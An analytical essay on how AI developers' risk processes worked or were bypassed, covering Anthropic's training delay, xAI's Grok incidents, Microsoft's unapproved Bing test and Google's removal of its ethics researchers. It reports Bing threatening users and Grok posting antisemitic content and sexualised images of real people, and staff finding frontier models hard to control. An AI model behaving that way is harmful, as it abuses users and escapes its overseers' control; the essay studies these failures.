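In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model weights better and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident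 or suspected incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Amodei didn't say who had proposed the delay or whether anyone had objected. The risk officer's duties include approving decisions about developing models, so he should have been involved, but neither he nor the board is credited in the announcement. We therefore can't tell from it whether the officer persuaded Amodei to delay or Amodei had wanted to all along.

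The delay was one of several costly steps. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work. The company has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones.

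Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Both could be right, because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research and its rivals haven't stopped, so a delay can set the company back a good deal without changing much for anyone else. Anthropic gave roughly this argument for dropping its pledge.

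Critics have other explanations for Anthropic's good behaviour. The company had gone public on 19 November. The day before, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) had announced a statement by scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders accusing Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while advertising its safety. A safety announcement was useful to the company that month. Amodei has pointed out that people can find an ulterior motive for any of Anthropic's sacrifices, such as holding back its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several of these cases, but doesn't suspect a scheme.

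Still, this is the best example at any developer of an expensive delay that neither an incident nor a written rule required. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed either an incident or a threshold in its framework. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can still pause after dropping its pledge to do so. It doesn't show that the pledge was unnecessary, because Anthropic chose how long the delay would last and what standard the model had to meet to end it. Anthropic never published that standard, so outsiders can't tell if it resumes too early.

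### Doubts among the staff

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought this could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

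OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make the model safe. This matters for risk functions because most of their procedures lead up to a release. If developers stop releasing their strongest models, the important decisions will be about what those models may do inside the company, where customers and journalists can't see the results.

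The report is a sign that people at these companies notice hazards. It is less clear how many, since "many" could mean fifty people or a thousand, and employees who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than those who don't. The report also doesn't establish whether their worries reached anyone through official channels. Anthropic must already have been considering its delay by then, so its management may have shared some of these worries.

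### xAI: a framework for other risks

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and planned in it to give each major risk an owner. The framework dealt with severe misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and with loss of control. None of the company's best-known failures since then has been of either kind.

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process for such changes. It promised to publish the instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

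Two months later Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on X. This time xAI blamed one of its own updates, which had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok imitate users' extremist posts. The new checks were meant to catch a rogue employee, but this update was apparently an ordinary change. xAI released its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts and later apologised for them.

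The harm was greater in the third case. Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to edit photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, which it posted publicly. xAI first limited the image tool to paying customers and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. CNN reported that Elon Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on the image tool, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left in the weeks before.

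xAI had a few safety staff, a published framework and an internal review rule that one person could evade. In its statements about the three incidents, it has not indicated that anyone responsible for risk assessed the changes beforehand. The corrections came after public outrage, and in the last case after governments had become involved. xAI had meanwhile softened the framework's wording, but stronger wording probably wouldn't have helped, because the framework didn't cover sexualised images. An ordinary test of what users would do with an image editor might have helped.

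### Microsoft: a board that nobody asked

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful new models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that the test had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board hadn't approved it. He said the board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft at first disputed his account but later acknowledged that the board hadn't approved the test.

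OpenAI's directors also learned about the missing approval by accident. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in a corridor and mentioned it after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had brought it up.

Microsoft launched the new Bing more widely in February 2023. Within days the chatbot was insulting and threatening users, and it told a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. People in India had apparently seen similar behaviour months earlier, so the company could have known about it before the launch, with or without a safety board.

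This case is good evidence that Microsoft bypassed its process, and it is clearer than any case at Anthropic or OpenAI. Microsoft had a challenge function meant for tests like this one, but nobody consulted it. Having that function also did not help the warning reach the directors. But nobody knows what the board would have decided if consulted. It might have approved a small test in one country, and the harm from Bing's outbursts was modest. The case is therefore poor evidence that following the process would have prevented anything.

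A simple technical control could have made the bypass harder. If nobody can release a model to users until a reviewer unlocks it, a team can't skip the review just by forgetting to ask for it.

### Google: removing the critics

Google's case is older and concerns people who studied risks but couldn't block a product. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru and several colleagues, including Mitchell, wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, for example that they absorb prejudice from their training data and produce fluent text that people trust too readily. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

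Gebru set conditions for staying at the company. In December 2020 Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, argued that the paper ignored relevant research and reached the internal reviewers too late. In February 2021 Google put its responsible AI work under Marian Croak, a long-serving vice president. The next day it dismissed Mitchell for moving confidential files out of the company. She had been looking through her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

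Google used its review process on the critics' paper rather than on the technology they were criticising. Managers may have had honest objections to the paper, which was partly a survey of other people's work. Even so, other researchers at Google with awkward findings would have learned that publishing them could end their careers there. This effect would not appear in the company's records, except perhaps as a drop in the number of such papers.

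Google now gives the job to more senior people. In April 2025 Google DeepMind described a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, which checks research and projects against the company's AI principles. An AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, makes recommendations about risks from extremely capable AI. People of that rank are harder to push out than the leaders of a research team, but they are also part of the management whose plans they review.

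The councils' standards can change too. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a list of uses it had promised not to pursue, including weapons. A month later it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in what it called an experimental version, about three weeks before publishing the model card. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. The councils may have examined the model thoroughly before it became available, but Google has since removed their names from its framework, and it seldom publishes their advice.

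### What a few cases can support

A single case can refute a sweeping claim. Microsoft's test in India shows that having a safety board doesn't guarantee that anyone will consult it, and Anthropic's delay shows that a leading developer will sometimes hold back a valuable model without being forced to. Cases can also reveal where a warning got lost. They can expose problems that statistics about banks would not have suggested, such as a company fixing its rules for unauthorised changes and then having the same kind of trouble with an authorised one.

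These case records can't show how often companies bypass their risk processes, because outsiders hear about incidents that were embarrassing and delays that the company chose to announce. Suppose a safety board reviews 95 of a company's 100 launches and the other five go ahead without review. Journalists find out about three of the five, because bypassing a board is news, and about two of the 95. Of the launches in the public record, 60% bypassed the board, compared with 5% of all launches.

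Public records can also overstate a risk lead's influence. If a risk lead objects to ten models and management overrules her on nine, the company may publicize the tenth. The employees who know about the other nine have usually signed confidentiality agreements.

Comparing the four companies with one another is also unreliable. Anthropic publishes its lapses and lets METR read internal reports, so its flaws are documented in detail, but nobody outside xAI knows what a similar review would find there. Differences unrelated to risk work could also explain why one company delayed a model and another released one the day after a scandal.

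The four cases are hard to compare because they involve different questions. At Anthropic, the question was whether to train a more powerful model; at xAI, what a chatbot would post; at Microsoft, whether to run a test; and at Google, whether to publish a paper. A risk lead who would have been useful in one case might have had nothing to do with the others.
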